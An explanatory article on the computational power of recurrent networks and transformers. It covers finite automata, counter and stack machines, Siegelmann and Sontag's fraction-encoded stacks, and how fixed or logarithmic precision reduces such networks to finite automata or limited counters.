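# Are transformers and recurrent networks Turing-complete under finite precision and bounded computation time?

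## What does it mean for a neural network to be Turing-complete?

A class of devices is Turing-complete if, for every function an algorithm can compute, some single device in the class computes it on inputs of every length. General-purpose programming languages are Turing-complete, but pocket calculators are not. The name comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple imaginary machine and argued that it could carry out any calculation a person can do by following fixed rules.

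In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent neural networks are Turing-complete, and since 2019 a series of papers has argued the same for transformers, the networks behind present-day language models. The proofs rely on assumptions that real networks do not meet, such as numbers with as many digits as the computation needs, or unlimited computation time after the input ends. Real networks store each number in a few bits and usually answer quickly. To describe what they can compute under those conditions, we need to compare them with machines weaker than Turing machines.

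### Automata, counters, stacks and tapes

Theorists compare machines by the formal languages they recognise. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings with an even number of a's. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others.

A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads its input string once from left to right, changes state according to each symbol, and accepts if it finishes in an accepting state. Two states are enough to check for an even number of a's, since the automaton can switch between them at every a. Finite automata recognise exactly the regular languages. The language $a^nb^n$ (some number of a's, then equally many b's) is not regular, because a fixed number of states cannot keep count of arbitrarily many a's. If a ten-state automaton is run separately on each string of one to eleven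 a's, at least two of the runs must end in the same state, say those with three and seven a's. The automaton then treats whatever follows identically, so if it accepts aaabbb, it also accepts seven a's followed by three b's. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer strings.

A counter machine is a finite automaton with a fixed number of integer counters, which it can raise, lower, reset and test for zero. One counter is enough to recognize $a^nb^n$. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, traces such a machine on aabb. The counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0, and the machine accepts because the counter ends at zero. On aaba, the last a comes after a b and sends the machine into a rejecting state. A second counter, which goes up on each b and down on each c, lets the machine recognize $a^nb^nc^n$.

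A machine with finitely many states and a fixed number of counters, each changing by at most one per symbol, cannot recognize palindromes, even when an x marks the middle, as in abbxbba. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) prove this in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*. After reading $n$ symbols, a machine with $|Q|$ states and $k$ counters can be in at most $|Q|(2n+1)^k$ configurations (combinations of state and counter values), but there are $2^n$ strings of $n$ a's and b's. With ten states, two counters and twenty symbols, that is 16,810 configurations for 1,048,576 strings. Two different first halves must therefore leave the machine in the same configuration, so it will accept both or reject both when the same second half follows, even if that second half completes a palindrome for only one of them.

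This proof depends on the machine working in real time, which means that it gets a constant number of steps per input symbol and must answer when the input ends. Without this time limit, two counters can simulate any Turing machine, a result from the early 1960s. The machine can double a counter by adding two units to the other counter for each unit it removes, so it can treat a counter as a binary number and append digits to it. This is slow, but faster methods exist for marked palindromes. *Bounded Counter Languages* (2012) describes a two-counter machine that needs on the order of $n^2/\log n$ steps to recognize them.

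A stack machine, or pushdown automaton, is a finite automaton with a stack of symbols, of which it can read and remove only the top one. It can recognise marked palindromes by putting the first half on the stack, then removing symbols one at a time after the marker and comparing them with the input. The same method checks nested brackets of several types. A counter machine cannot do this because, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains, the order of the brackets matters as well as their number. But a single stack cannot recognise $a^nb^nc^n$, because matching the a's against the b's empties the stack and leaves nothing to check the c's against. So real-time counter machines and stack machines each recognise languages that the other cannot. Merrill also found that counter machines can check whether a Boolean expression written with its operators in front, such as "or 0 1",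 is well formed, but cannot in general evaluate it.

A pushdown automaton with two stacks is as strong as a Turing machine, because one stack can hold the part of the tape to the left of the head and the other the part to the right. A Turing machine has a finite set of states, a tape of cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a finite table, which gives the new state, the symbol to write, and whether to move left or right. Jeff Erickson's University of Illinois lecture notes *Turing Machines* (2016) work through a machine for $0^n1^n0^n$, which is $a^nb^nc^n$ with the last symbol the same as the first. The machine marks the first 0, moves right to cross off a 1 and then a 0 from the last group, returns to its mark and starts again. When no unmarked 0 remains at the front, it checks that no other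 symbols are left over. It takes 23 steps on the string 001100.

A Turing machine can move back along its tape and overwrite what it wrote. There is no limit on how much tape it can use, and it can run forever. Turing proved that no Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every machine and every input, whether that machine will stop on that input.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

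A recurrent network looks much like an automaton. It keeps a state vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and updates it once per symbol by one rule, $h_t = R(x_t, h_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ encodes the current symbol and $h_{t-1}$ is the previous state. In the simplest version, each new entry is a weighted sum of the old entries and the input, squashed into the range between −1 and 1. A small classifier then uses the final state to accept or reject the input. Training sets the weights in $R$, which stay the same for every symbol and input.

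A transformer processes a sequence through a fixed number of layers instead of carrying a state from symbol to symbol. It first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector and adds a positional encoding, numbers that represent the token's position in the sequence. Each layer then updates all the vectors. For every position, attention computes a score $s_j$ for each position $j$ it may use and converts the scores into weights by the softmax formula $\alpha_j = e^{s_j}/\sum_i e^{s_i}$. It uses these weights to average vectors computed from those positions. Finally, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Many proofs replace softmax with hard attention, which uses only the highest-scoring positions.

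Language models use a transformer in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. At the last position, the transformer outputs a probability for every possible next token. A decoding rule picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the network runs again on the longer sequence. A transformer can therefore generate intermediate tokens and use them as input before it produces an answer, which is called chain of thought. The context window is the most recent tokens that the transformer can attend to when it produces the next one.

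### Time, space and circuits

Complexity theory uses time and memory to classify the wide range of computational power between finite automata and Turing machines. TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine solves in $t(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, up to a constant factor. SPACE(s) is the class that it solves with $s(n)$ tape cells, again up to a constant factor and not counting the cells that hold the input. Marked palindromes lie in SPACE(log n), since a machine can compare the two ends and work inwards while storing only two positions, each of which takes about $\log n$ binary digits. Time limits space, because a machine that runs for $t$ steps can visit at most about $t$ cells. Space also limits the time a machine can run before it stops or loops forever, because a machine that uses $s$ cells, with $s$ at least $\log n$, has at most exponentially many configurations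 in $s$.

Transformers have a fixed number of layers, so theorists compare a single pass through one to a Boolean circuit instead. A circuit is an arrangement of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where a majority gate outputs 1 if at least half its inputs are 1. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) lists sorting and the multiplication and division of integers among the problems in TC0. Researchers widely believe that the limit on depth keeps some regular languages out of TC0, even though a finite automaton can recognize them.

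### The definition

Cui, Wei and He (2026) give the standard definition in *Position*, a paper about the computing power of transformers. A function is computable if some Turing machine halts with the right output on every input where the function has a value, and never halts on the others. A collection of devices is Turing-complete if, for every computable function, it contains a device that computes that function.

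So the property belongs to a collection, such as all recurrent networks of a certain design, and different functions may require different weights. Some authors do apply the term to a single device. *Neural Computers* (2026) calls a network with fixed weights Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, some initial content of its memory makes it emulate that machine. Turing's universal machine, which takes the description of any other machine as part of its input and imitates it, connects the two usages. If a Turing-complete collection contains a network that computes what the universal machine computes, that one network can run every program.

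The definition also requires one device to handle inputs of every length. Most of the difficulties with neural networks come from this requirement. For any length limit, such as a million symbols, there is a finite automaton that recognises $a^nb^n$ correctly up to that limit, because it can have a separate state for every count. If recognising languages up to a fixed length were enough, finite automata would be Turing-complete. Strobl and colleagues note more generally that with a maximum length, every language becomes finite and many of the differences between classes of languages disappear.

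Unbounded length requires unbounded memory, but not infinite memory. At any moment a Turing machine has visited only finitely many cells, so its tape could just as well be short and gain a cell whenever the head reaches the end. Princeton's *Universality*, an online textbook chapter, points out that a machine that starts with infinitely many symbols on its tape is strictly stronger than a Turing machine, since the symbols could encode answers that no algorithm can find. A network whose weights are arbitrary real numbers has the same advantage, because each weight can have infinitely many digits.

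### Four resources

Whether a given kind of network is Turing-complete depends on how many bits it uses to store each number, how many steps it gets per input symbol, whether its memory can grow, and whether the same model is used for inputs of every length.

The number of bits matters because a network can use a number as a tape, and even a fraction can store any amount of information if there is no limit on its digits. Under fixed precision, every number has a constant number of bits however long the input is, as in real hardware. Under logarithmic precision, the number of bits grows in proportion to the logarithm of the length of the input or computation, which is just enough to count positions. Under unbounded precision, numbers can have as many bits as the computation needs.

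A two-counter machine cannot recognise palindromes in real time, but with unlimited steps it can compute anything computable. A recurrent network gets extra steps by continuing to update after its input ends, and a transformer gets them by writing intermediate tokens before its answer.

Extra computation time adds little if memory is fixed, because a device with a fixed number of configurations eventually repeats one. *Neural Computers* concludes that recurrent networks are Turing-complete only asymptotically, as a class, because any one network with finite precision has a fixed memory. According to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), designs that are Turing-complete usually run the same module in a loop and give it access to unbounded memory.

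The last resource is easy to overlook. Some theorems supply one model for all inputs, and others supply a separate model for each input length. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) finds that the literature calls both kinds of construction "Turing-complete". Circuits show why the difference matters. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so each input length needs its own circuit. If a language contains only strings of 1s, there is just one possible string of each length, and a trivial circuit can have the right answer for that length built in. Strobl and colleagues note that a family of tiny circuits can therefore recognise even languages that no Turing machine can decide. No algorithm could choose the right circuits for such a language. To rule out these families, theorists require uniformity, which means that a simple procedure must generate the circuit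 for length $n$ from $n$ itself. Boaz Barak's textbook *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science* (2019) describes an algorithm, by contrast, as one finite recipe for inputs of any length.

### The objection from finite memory

Every physical computer has finite memory, so it might seem that nothing anyone can build is Turing-complete and that asking whether neural networks are is pointless. This argument came up on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on Noosphere89's post *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?* (2025). One commenter, β-redex, argued that a computer with $n$ bits in total, including its working memory, disk and registers, has $2^n$ possible states and is therefore a finite automaton. Its halting problem is solvable, because after $2^n$ steps it must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will loop forever. Another commenter,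 jbash, added that nobody can obtain unlimited tape, time or energy, and that a useful sense of what a machine "can" do ought to reflect this.

The objection is right about any particular physical computer. The usual reply is that Turing-completeness describes programs, and that the test is whether one could add memory without changing the program. In an essay quoted by Noosphere89, Hessam Akhlaghpour argues that the system's descriptor, meaning its program text or table of states, must not limit memory, though physics and budgets may. For example, if a short program that recognises $a^nb^n$ using integers of any size runs out of memory on an enormous string, one can run the same program on a larger computer and get the right answer. The Princeton chapter compares this to a service contract for ordering more memory whenever it runs short, and calls the Turing machine "a model of computing,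 not of computers". A finite automaton can't be extended this way because its state table fixes its limit, and a string beyond that limit requires a different table.

Noosphere89 came to regard the dispute as mostly one of definitions, which seems fair. Still, the reply's definition is more useful than the objector's, which puts a laptop and a traffic light in the same class. jbash is right that a program needing more energy than anyone can supply solves nothing in practice, but TIME and SPACE complexity describe that limit better than a blanket denial of Turing-completeness.

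Whether a neural network can use more memory without becoming a different network depends on where it keeps its memory. A recurrent network whose state consists of a thousand 32-bit numbers can retain at most 32,000 bits about its input. Installing more memory in the computer doesn't help, because the update rule has no way to use it. Adding neurons requires new weights, which makes it a different network. Storing the state in longer numbers is a less clear case, since the weights can stay the same while the arithmetic becomes more precise. Akhlaghpour accepts this in *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023), a blog post otherwise sceptical of universality claims. He compares switching to higher precision to switching to a computer with more memory, provided that no step requires infinitely many digits. Cui and colleagues hold that precision that grows with the input turns one model into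 a series of different ones.

In a transformer, the sequence of tokens can act as memory that is separate from the weights and grows as the model generates text. Akhlaghpour originally argued in a post that a finite-state machine could simulate any transformer, which would mean that transformers are not Turing-complete, but later withdrew the claim because the attention mechanism itself does not limit the number of tokens it can cover. The same weights can run on a longer sequence, at least if the positional encoding is defined for the new positions. But deployed language models have a fixed context window, and Cui and colleagues argue that what such a model can compute depends on the rule that decides which tokens enter the window.

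## How can a recurrent network with a fixed number of neurons simulate a Turing machine?

To simulate a Turing machine, a network with a fixed number of neurons must store an unlimited tape. Binary neurons, which McCulloch and Pitts studied in 1943, cannot do this, because $N$ of them have at most $2^N$ joint states and so form a finite automaton. Siegelmann and Sontag instead encoded the tape in the digits of the neurons' values.

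Jordan Pollack had built a universal network with a fixed number of neurons in his 1987 doctoral thesis, but his neurons multiplied each other's values. He conjectured that they had to, and many researchers agreed. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, refuted the conjecture with neurons that only add. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the neurons' previous values and the input, then applies the saturated-linear function, which clips the sum to the range from 0 to 1:

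$$\sigma(x) = \min(1, \max(0, x))$$

The network updates its neurons by the rule $x(t+1) = \sigma(Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c)$, where $x$ is the list of neuron values, $u$ is the input, and $A$, $B$ and $c$ hold fixed rational weights. Because $\sigma$ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, a neuron can carry a long fraction exactly from one step to the next.

### Storing a stack as a fraction

The 1991 network simulates a machine with three unary stacks, each of which holds only one kind of symbol and so works as a counter. It stores a stack of height $s$ as the binary fraction 0.11…1 with $s$ ones. Adding a symbol turns the value $q$ into $\frac{1}{2}q + \frac{1}{2}$, removing one turns it into $2q - 1$, and $\sigma(2q)$ is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise. Three such stacks are enough to simulate any Turing machine, but Siegelmann and Sontag later noted that the simulation is exponentially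 slower than the original machine. To represent a tape with twenty binary symbols, a counter has to reach about a million, one unit at a time.

In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) removed the slowdown by storing the symbols themselves. They start from the two-stack form of a Turing machine described earlier, with binary symbols. If the symbol under the head is on top of the right-hand stack, the machine writes a symbol and moves right by popping that stack and pushing the new symbol onto the left-hand one. An empty stack means the head has reached unused tape.

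Each stack is one number $q$, written in base 4. The top symbol gives the first digit after the point, the next symbol gives the second digit, and so on. A 0 on the stack becomes the digit 1, a 1 becomes the digit 3, and the empty stack has the value 0. The stack 1, 0, 1 (top first) is therefore 0.313 in base 4:

$$q = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} = \frac{55}{64}$$

Each stack operation is now a weighted sum, and two of the operations then apply $\sigma$ to that sum. In the formulas, $I$ is the symbol to push or, for a pop, the symbol on top of the stack.

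| Operation | Formula | Result on the stack 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ | $\sigma(23/16) = 1$ |
| Test for emptiness | $\sigma(4q)$ | $\sigma(55/16) = 1$, so not empty |
| Pop | $4q - 2I - 1$ | $55/16 - 3 = 7/16$, the stack 0, 1 |
| Push 0 | $\frac{1}{4}q + \frac{1}{2}I + \frac{1}{4}$ | $119/256$, the stack 0, 1, 0, 1 |

Multiplying by 4 moves the first digit in front of the point, and subtracting $2I + 1$, which is 3 if the top symbol is 1 and 1 if it is 0, removes that digit. After the pop, the network correctly reads the new top as $\sigma(4 \cdot 7/16 - 2) = \sigma(-1/4) = 0$.

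Ordinary binary would not work as simply. A stack holding only a 1 would be 0.1, or one half, and a 0 followed by many 1s would be 0.0111…1, which gets as close to one half as you like when more 1s are added. A neuron with fixed weights is a continuous function, so it cannot output 0 for every stack with 0 on top and 1 for every stack with 1 on top. A stack of 0s would also have the same value as an empty stack. With the digits 1 and 3 in base 4, a stack with 0 on top lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top lies between 3/4 and 1. The reading formula rises from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4, where no stack value falls. The possible values form a Cantor set, a set with gaps at every scale, so the gap is still there after each pop.

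### Choosing the operation without multiplying

The network must also select the right operation at each step. It represents the machine's control state with one neuron per state, and only the current state's neuron is on. For two bits $a$ and $b$, the neuron $\sigma(a + b - 1)$ is on only if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so a similar neuron can detect any combination of a control state and the values read from the stacks.

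Siegelmann and Sontag switch a stack value $q$ on and off with $\sigma(q + r - 1)$, where $r$ is a control bit. If $r$ is 1 the result is $q$, and if $r$ is 0 the result is 0, because $q - 1$ is never positive. The neuron thus computes the product $rq$ by addition, where Pollack thought a multiplication was needed. For each stack, the network computes four candidate values (leave it alone, push 0, push 1, pop), sets three of them to 0 in this way, and adds the results.

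*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), which implements the construction, uses balanced parentheses as an example. One stack holds the unread input, and the other collects opening parentheses that have no partner yet. Write an opening parenthesis as 1 and a closing one as 0. On the input (()), the formulas give these values:

| Symbol processed | Unread input | Unmatched parentheses |
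|---|---|---|
| none yet | 245/256 | 0 |
| ( | 53/64 | 3/4 |
| ( | 5/16 | 15/16 |
| ) | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| ) | 0 | 0 |

Both stacks are empty at the end, so the machine accepts. One counter could do this task, but the same circuitry can simulate any two-stack machine with changes only to the detectors and their weights.

### How large the networks are

Siegelmann and Sontag estimated in 1991 that a network of fewer than 100,000 neurons could simulate a universal Turing machine, and so run every program. In 1992 they reduced the number to 1,058. They converted Marvin Minsky's universal machine, which has 7 states and 4 symbols, into a two-stack machine with 84 control states, then applied their formula of $12s + 50$ neurons for $s$ states. Most of the neurons detect combinations of the control state and what is on top of each stack. A stack can be empty, have a 0 on top or have a 1 on top, so two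 stacks give nine combinations for every control state.

The 1992 network has four layers, so it takes four steps to simulate each step of the Turing machine. A small extra circuit counts the four steps so that no part of the network uses an unfinished result. In her doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993), Siegelmann reduced the design to two layers and 886 neurons, 16 of which handle input and output. She called the neuron count a very conservative estimate.

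The dissertation then merges the two layers, which gives one network step per machine step. The count of 886 is for the two-layer version. The merged network needs a different number system because, without the intermediate clipping, the switched-off candidates become negative numbers, and the network must add readings from several stacks before clipping. The negative readings must be large enough to outweigh the positive ones, so the gaps between valid values must be wider. For two stacks, Siegelmann uses base 40 with the digits 31 and 39. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) credits this one-step refinement to the pair's 1995 journal article.

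The equivalence also means that no algorithm can decide, for every network of this kind, whether a particular neuron will ever take the value 0, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. The question is decidable for networks of on-off neurons, which have only finitely many states to check.

### Integer, rational and real weights

The computational power of these networks depends on what kind of numbers their weights can be. Siegelmann's dissertation gives this relationship for networks whose neurons all start at 0, with and without a limit on computation time. P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length.

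| Weights | No time limit | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | regular languages | regular languages |
| Rational numbers | all languages a Turing machine can decide | P |
| Real numbers | all languages | P/poly |

A network with integer weights is a finite automaton. The weighted sum of 0s and 1s is then an integer, and $\sigma$ turns every integer into 0 or 1, so every neuron stays at 0 or 1. Conversely, for any automaton with $k$ states, Siegelmann builds a network of $3k + 2$ neurons that simulates it.

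A single fractional weight, such as 1/4, is enough to let the network push digits into a neuron's value. In one version of the proof, Siegelmann needs only fractions with denominators up to 4 and numerators between −4 and 8. Each weight therefore fits into a few bits, while the neuron values grow longer during the computation.

In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1994) showed how a network can store an infinite family of circuits in the digits of one real weight. This lets it solve any problem in P/poly, the class of problems solvable by families of polynomial-size circuits that need not be uniform. In the dissertation's version, the weight is a decimal fraction with only odd digits, which again leaves gaps between the possible values. A 9 marks the start of a circuit and a 7 the start of a layer. A NOT gate that takes the second of three inputs becomes 133353,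 in which 1 marks the start of the gate, 33 means NOT, and 353 picks out the second input. For an input of length $n$, the network reads digits from the weight until it reaches the $n$th circuit, copies that circuit, and runs it on the input. About 1,000 neurons are enough for every circuit family, and only that one weight has to differ between families.

Every language has circuits of exponential size, because a circuit can contain a table of the answers. A network with real weights can therefore recognise any language in exponential time, including undecidable ones. Polynomial time is enough for some undecidable languages. Siegelmann (1998), in *Neural Dynamics With Stochasticity*, gives the example of the halting problem written in unary, for which the weight needs to supply only one answer per input length.

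This power beyond Turing machines comes entirely from the digits already in the weight. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the first $q$ steps of a computation depend only on a number of digits proportional to $q$. If an algorithm could produce the digits of the weights, a Turing machine could generate as many as it needed and simulate the network, so the network would be no more powerful than a Turing machine. To get more power, somebody would have to find a weight with uncomputable digits and set it exactly. Siegelmann and Sontag defend real weights as a model of analog systems, whose behaviour depends on physical constants, such as resistances, that nobody can measure exactly. They concede that rational constants would produce the same qualitative behaviour over any finite time interval. For an ordinary computer program, only the rational row matters.

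### What the simulation costs in bits

Each symbol on a stack is one base-4 digit, which takes two bits. The stack 1, 0, 1 is 0.110111 in binary, where the pairs 11, 01 and 11 represent the three symbols. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold $24/2 = 12$ symbols. The remaining bits store the sign and exponent and don't add room for more symbols. With two stacks, the simulated machine has a tape of at most 24 cells. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, enough for 26 symbols per stack.

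The thirteenth symbol causes an error. Suppose a stack of thirteen symbols has a 1 on top, and its last two symbols are 0 and then 1 at the bottom. Its value needs 26 binary places. When the computer rounds to 24, the last two base-4 digits, 1 and 3, become a single 2. After eleven pops the neuron holds 1/2 instead of 7/16. The network reads the 0 correctly, and popping it leaves 1 instead of 3/4, which the network correctly reads as a 1. But popping that 1 gives $4 - 2 - 1 = 1$ instead of 0. The stack should now be empty, but the network reads another 1 however many times it pops. If the bottom symbol had been a 0, rounding would just have deleted it.

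The faster network fits fewer symbols in each number because it uses base-40 digits, which take about 5.3 bits each. A 32-bit number has room for only about four symbols.

Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues show in *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation* that, for any reasonable bound $S(n)$ at least as large as the input length $n$, networks that use on the order of $S(n)$ bits per number recognise exactly the languages in SPACE($S$). A network can therefore simulate a longer tape by using more bits per number, without adding neurons. Simulating a machine that uses a million tape cells takes around two million bits, spread over the network's two stack neurons. Balcázar and colleagues point out that arithmetic hardware seldom handles more than 64 bits, and that longer numbers require software and are eventually limited by the computer's memory. If the number of bits is fixed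 in advance, the network can represent only finitely many different tapes, however long it runs.

### What it costs in time

The network receives its input on two lines. One carries the symbols, one per step, and the other carries a 1 as long as there is input. The symbols arrive in reverse order, and a neuron pushes them onto its own stack, so the first symbol of the string ends up on top. The network starts to simulate the machine only when the second line drops to 0. It then runs for as long as the machine does, taking four steps per machine step in the 1992 version. The machine for $0^n1^n0^n$ described earlier takes 23 steps on the string 001100. Simulating it would take the network more than $4 \times 23 = 92$ steps after the sixth symbol, because that machine marks its tape with extra symbols, which the network would have to encode in binary.

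The terms "linear time" and "real time" in these papers are misleading to a present-day reader. Siegelmann and Sontag wrote that their 1992 simulation runs in linear time, but *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that this means linear in the running time of the simulated machine, not in the length of the input. Similarly, "real time" in Siegelmann's 1993 dissertation means that the network takes one step for each step of the machine. If the machine takes a billion steps on ten symbols, her network also takes about a billion steps and still runs in real time by her definition. For the counter machines described earlier, real time is measured against the length of the input.

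The two meanings coincide only when the simulated machine reads a new symbol at every step and answers at the end. Simulating such a machine requires the faster network. Balcázar and colleagues note that a network taking four steps per machine step would miss input symbols, because a new one arrives at every network step. The 1992 network avoids this problem by loading the whole input before the simulated machine takes its first step.

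## What is left of a recurrent network when its numbers have fixed precision?

A recurrent network with $d$ neurons, each of which stores its value in $b$ bits, has at most $2^{db}$ states. Its weights and rounding rule are fixed, so the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The network is therefore a finite automaton and recognises only regular languages.

Running the network longer does not make it more powerful. Once the input has ended, each state determines the next, so the state at the end of the input already determines the answer. An automaton with the same states can therefore skip the extra steps.

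### Small and large networks

A recurrent network with two three-bit neurons has 64 possible states. Like the ten-state automaton described earlier, it must reach the same state after reading two different numbers of a's, so it misclassifies some input with at most 65 a's when recognizing $a^nb^n$.

A thousand neurons of 32 bits have $2^{32{,}000}$ joint states, a number with 9,633 digits. The same argument applies, but it guarantees a mistake on $a^nb^n$ only for strings too long for anyone to write down. Marked palindromes require a different state for every possible first half, so they force a mistake much sooner, at first halves of 32,001 symbols. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to 15.6 bits, so the network can store at most about 2,050 arbitrary tokens exactly.

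The counting argument rules out nothing on shorter inputs. An automaton with $2^{32{,}000}$ states can give every binary string of up to 31,999 symbols its own state, so it can answer any yes-or-no question about those strings. A network can therefore behave like a counter machine or a stack machine on every input that anyone tests and still be a finite automaton.

Still, a given network design can represent only a small fraction of these automata. A thousand-neuron network has about a million weights, or 32 million bits, which is far too few to specify a separate transition for each state. The network therefore needs a rule that treats many states alike, such as "add one", and its update formula determines which rules it can implement.

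### Exactly the finite automata

The counting argument gives only an upper limit, but fixed-precision networks can reach it. Korsky and Berwick (2019) proved in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* that fixed-precision networks whose neurons use the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, recognise exactly the regular languages while reading one symbol per step.

Their construction has one neuron for every pair of an input symbol and an automaton state. The two-state automaton that checks whether a binary string has an even number of 1s therefore needs four neurons: (0, even), (1, even), (0, odd) and (1, odd). Exactly one of them has the value 1 at any time, and it records the last symbol and the current state. Suppose the state is odd and the next symbol is 1. The neuron (1, even) receives 1 from the input, because its symbol matches, and 1 from the active neuron, because reading a 1 in the odd state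 leads to the even state. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its total, so (1, even) ends at $2 - 1 = 1$. Every other neuron receives at most 1 and ends at 0. All values stay at 0 or 1, so one bit per neuron is enough.

Korsky and Berwick prove the same equivalence for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a popular recurrent network that computes at every step how much of its old state to keep. Their proof assumes rounded versions of the GRU's two smooth functions, chosen so that the equations hold exactly.

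They also show what the same ReLU networks gain from unbounded precision. Six neurons can check nested brackets of any fixed number of types in real time, storing the open brackets as digits of a fraction, much as in Siegelmann and Sontag's stacks. From this they conclude that such networks can recognise every context-free language, the class that stack machines recognise. This argument is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a theorem that turns any context-free language into a bracket language by relabelling its symbols, and the network would have to do that relabelling itself. In a palindrome with no marked midpoint, for example, an a counts as an opening bracket in the first half and a closing bracket in the second, and a network reading from left to right cannot tell which half it is in.

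The probabilities a language model outputs can require growing precision even when the underlying process has finitely many states. Suppose a process flips a fair coin and then writes a string of b's, continuing at each step with probability 0.9 after heads or 0.5 after tails. The chance of another b is 0.7 at first, 0.757 after one b and 0.806 after two, and it keeps rising towards 0.9 without repeating a value, so a network with finitely many states can only approximate the sequence. *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models* (Svete, Nowak and colleagues, 2024) proves that ReLU networks can reproduce any such finite-state process exactly if the number of bits may grow in proportion to the length of the string and the output layer can assign a probability of zero.

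### Counting in an LSTM cell

Different update formulas give access to different automata, and counting shows this most clearly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), for years the standard recurrent design, keeps a memory cell $c_t$ next to its ordinary state and updates it by

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{c}_t.$$

The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. If both gates are 1 and the proposed change is 1 on an a and −1 on a b, the cell counts the number of a's minus the number of b's. Weiss and colleagues point out that this solution is easy to find and keep because the gates are at their extreme values, and a strong enough signal in the right direction holds a gate near its extreme.

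The simple recurrent network squashes its state into the range from −1 to 1 at every step, so it cannot count by repeatedly adding one. A GRU replaces its state with a weighted average of the old state and a squashed proposal, so its state also stays in that range. Either network could represent larger counts with smaller differences between state values, but that takes more and more digits after the point. With eight binary digits after the point, a number in that range can take at most 513 values.

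Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network cannot count in binary, with one neuron per digit, if one symbol must raise the count and another must lower it. Replacing the "up" symbol with the "down" symbol changes each neuron's sum, before the squashing function is applied, by an amount that does not depend on the state. At a count of 1 (binary 001), going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so the up symbol must contribute more to the middle digit than the down symbol. At a count of 3 (011), going up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so it must contribute less, which is a contradiction. The proof excludes only this encoding. The network can still simulate an automaton with a separate state for every count, but then the number of neurons grows with the highest count instead of with its logarithm.

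Weiss and colleagues tested what LSTMs and GRUs learn in training. They trained networks with one layer and ten dimensions on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 100 and on $a^nb^nc^n$ with $n$ up to 50. They trained each network until it reached perfect accuracy on held-out examples from the same range, then looked for the lengths at which it failed. They also measured accuracy on 1,000 random strings per language, with $n$ up to 200 for $a^nb^n$ and up to 150 for $a^nb^nc^n$, in which the letter counts were equal or nearly equal.

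| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$: wrong answers begin | above $n = 256$ | above $n = 38$ |
| $a^nb^nc^n$: wrong answers begin | above $n = 100$ | by $n = 9$ |
| $a^nb^n$: accuracy on random strings | 100% | 87.0% |
| $a^nb^nc^n$: accuracy on random strings | 98.6% | 86.9% |

The GRU made errors inside its training range, where it accepted strings with one b too many. One dimension of the LSTM's memory cell rose steadily on the a's and fell on the b's. The LSTM failed on long strings because its gates were not quite at their extreme values. If a cell adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, it is off by a whole unit after 100 of each. These LSTMs learned to count imprecisely, and the errors added up long before the computer's numerical precision became a limit.

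### Why counting needs logarithmic precision

Weiss and colleagues use "finite precision" differently from Korsky and Berwick. As Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024) explain in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, Weiss and colleagues limit the digits after the point but allow any number before it. Korsky and Berwick limit the total number of digits. This difference explains why Korsky and Berwick's theorem seems to contradict Weiss and colleagues' description of finite-precision ReLU networks and LSTMs as stronger than finite automata.

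On real hardware, an LSTM can count only up to a limit. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but adding 1 to that gives 16,777,216 again. The same thing happens at 2,048 in the 16-bit format and at 256 in bfloat16, a format common in training language models. So an LSTM that uses fixed-size numbers is a finite automaton, though it can still count accurately below its limit.

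Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) note in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that a counter going up to $t$ takes $t + 1$ values and so needs $\log_2(t + 1)$ bits. Any fixed number of bits is too few for long enough inputs, but each additional bit doubles the range. Counting therefore requires precision that grows with input length, though logarithmic growth is enough.

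Logarithmic precision is not enough to implement a stack. Ten numbers of $2\log_2 n$ bits each have $n^{20}$ joint states, which is fewer than the $2^n$ possible first halves of a marked palindrome once $n$ reaches 144. Weiss and colleagues' argument for counter machines therefore applies to any recurrent network with logarithmic precision that must answer in real time, whatever its update rule.

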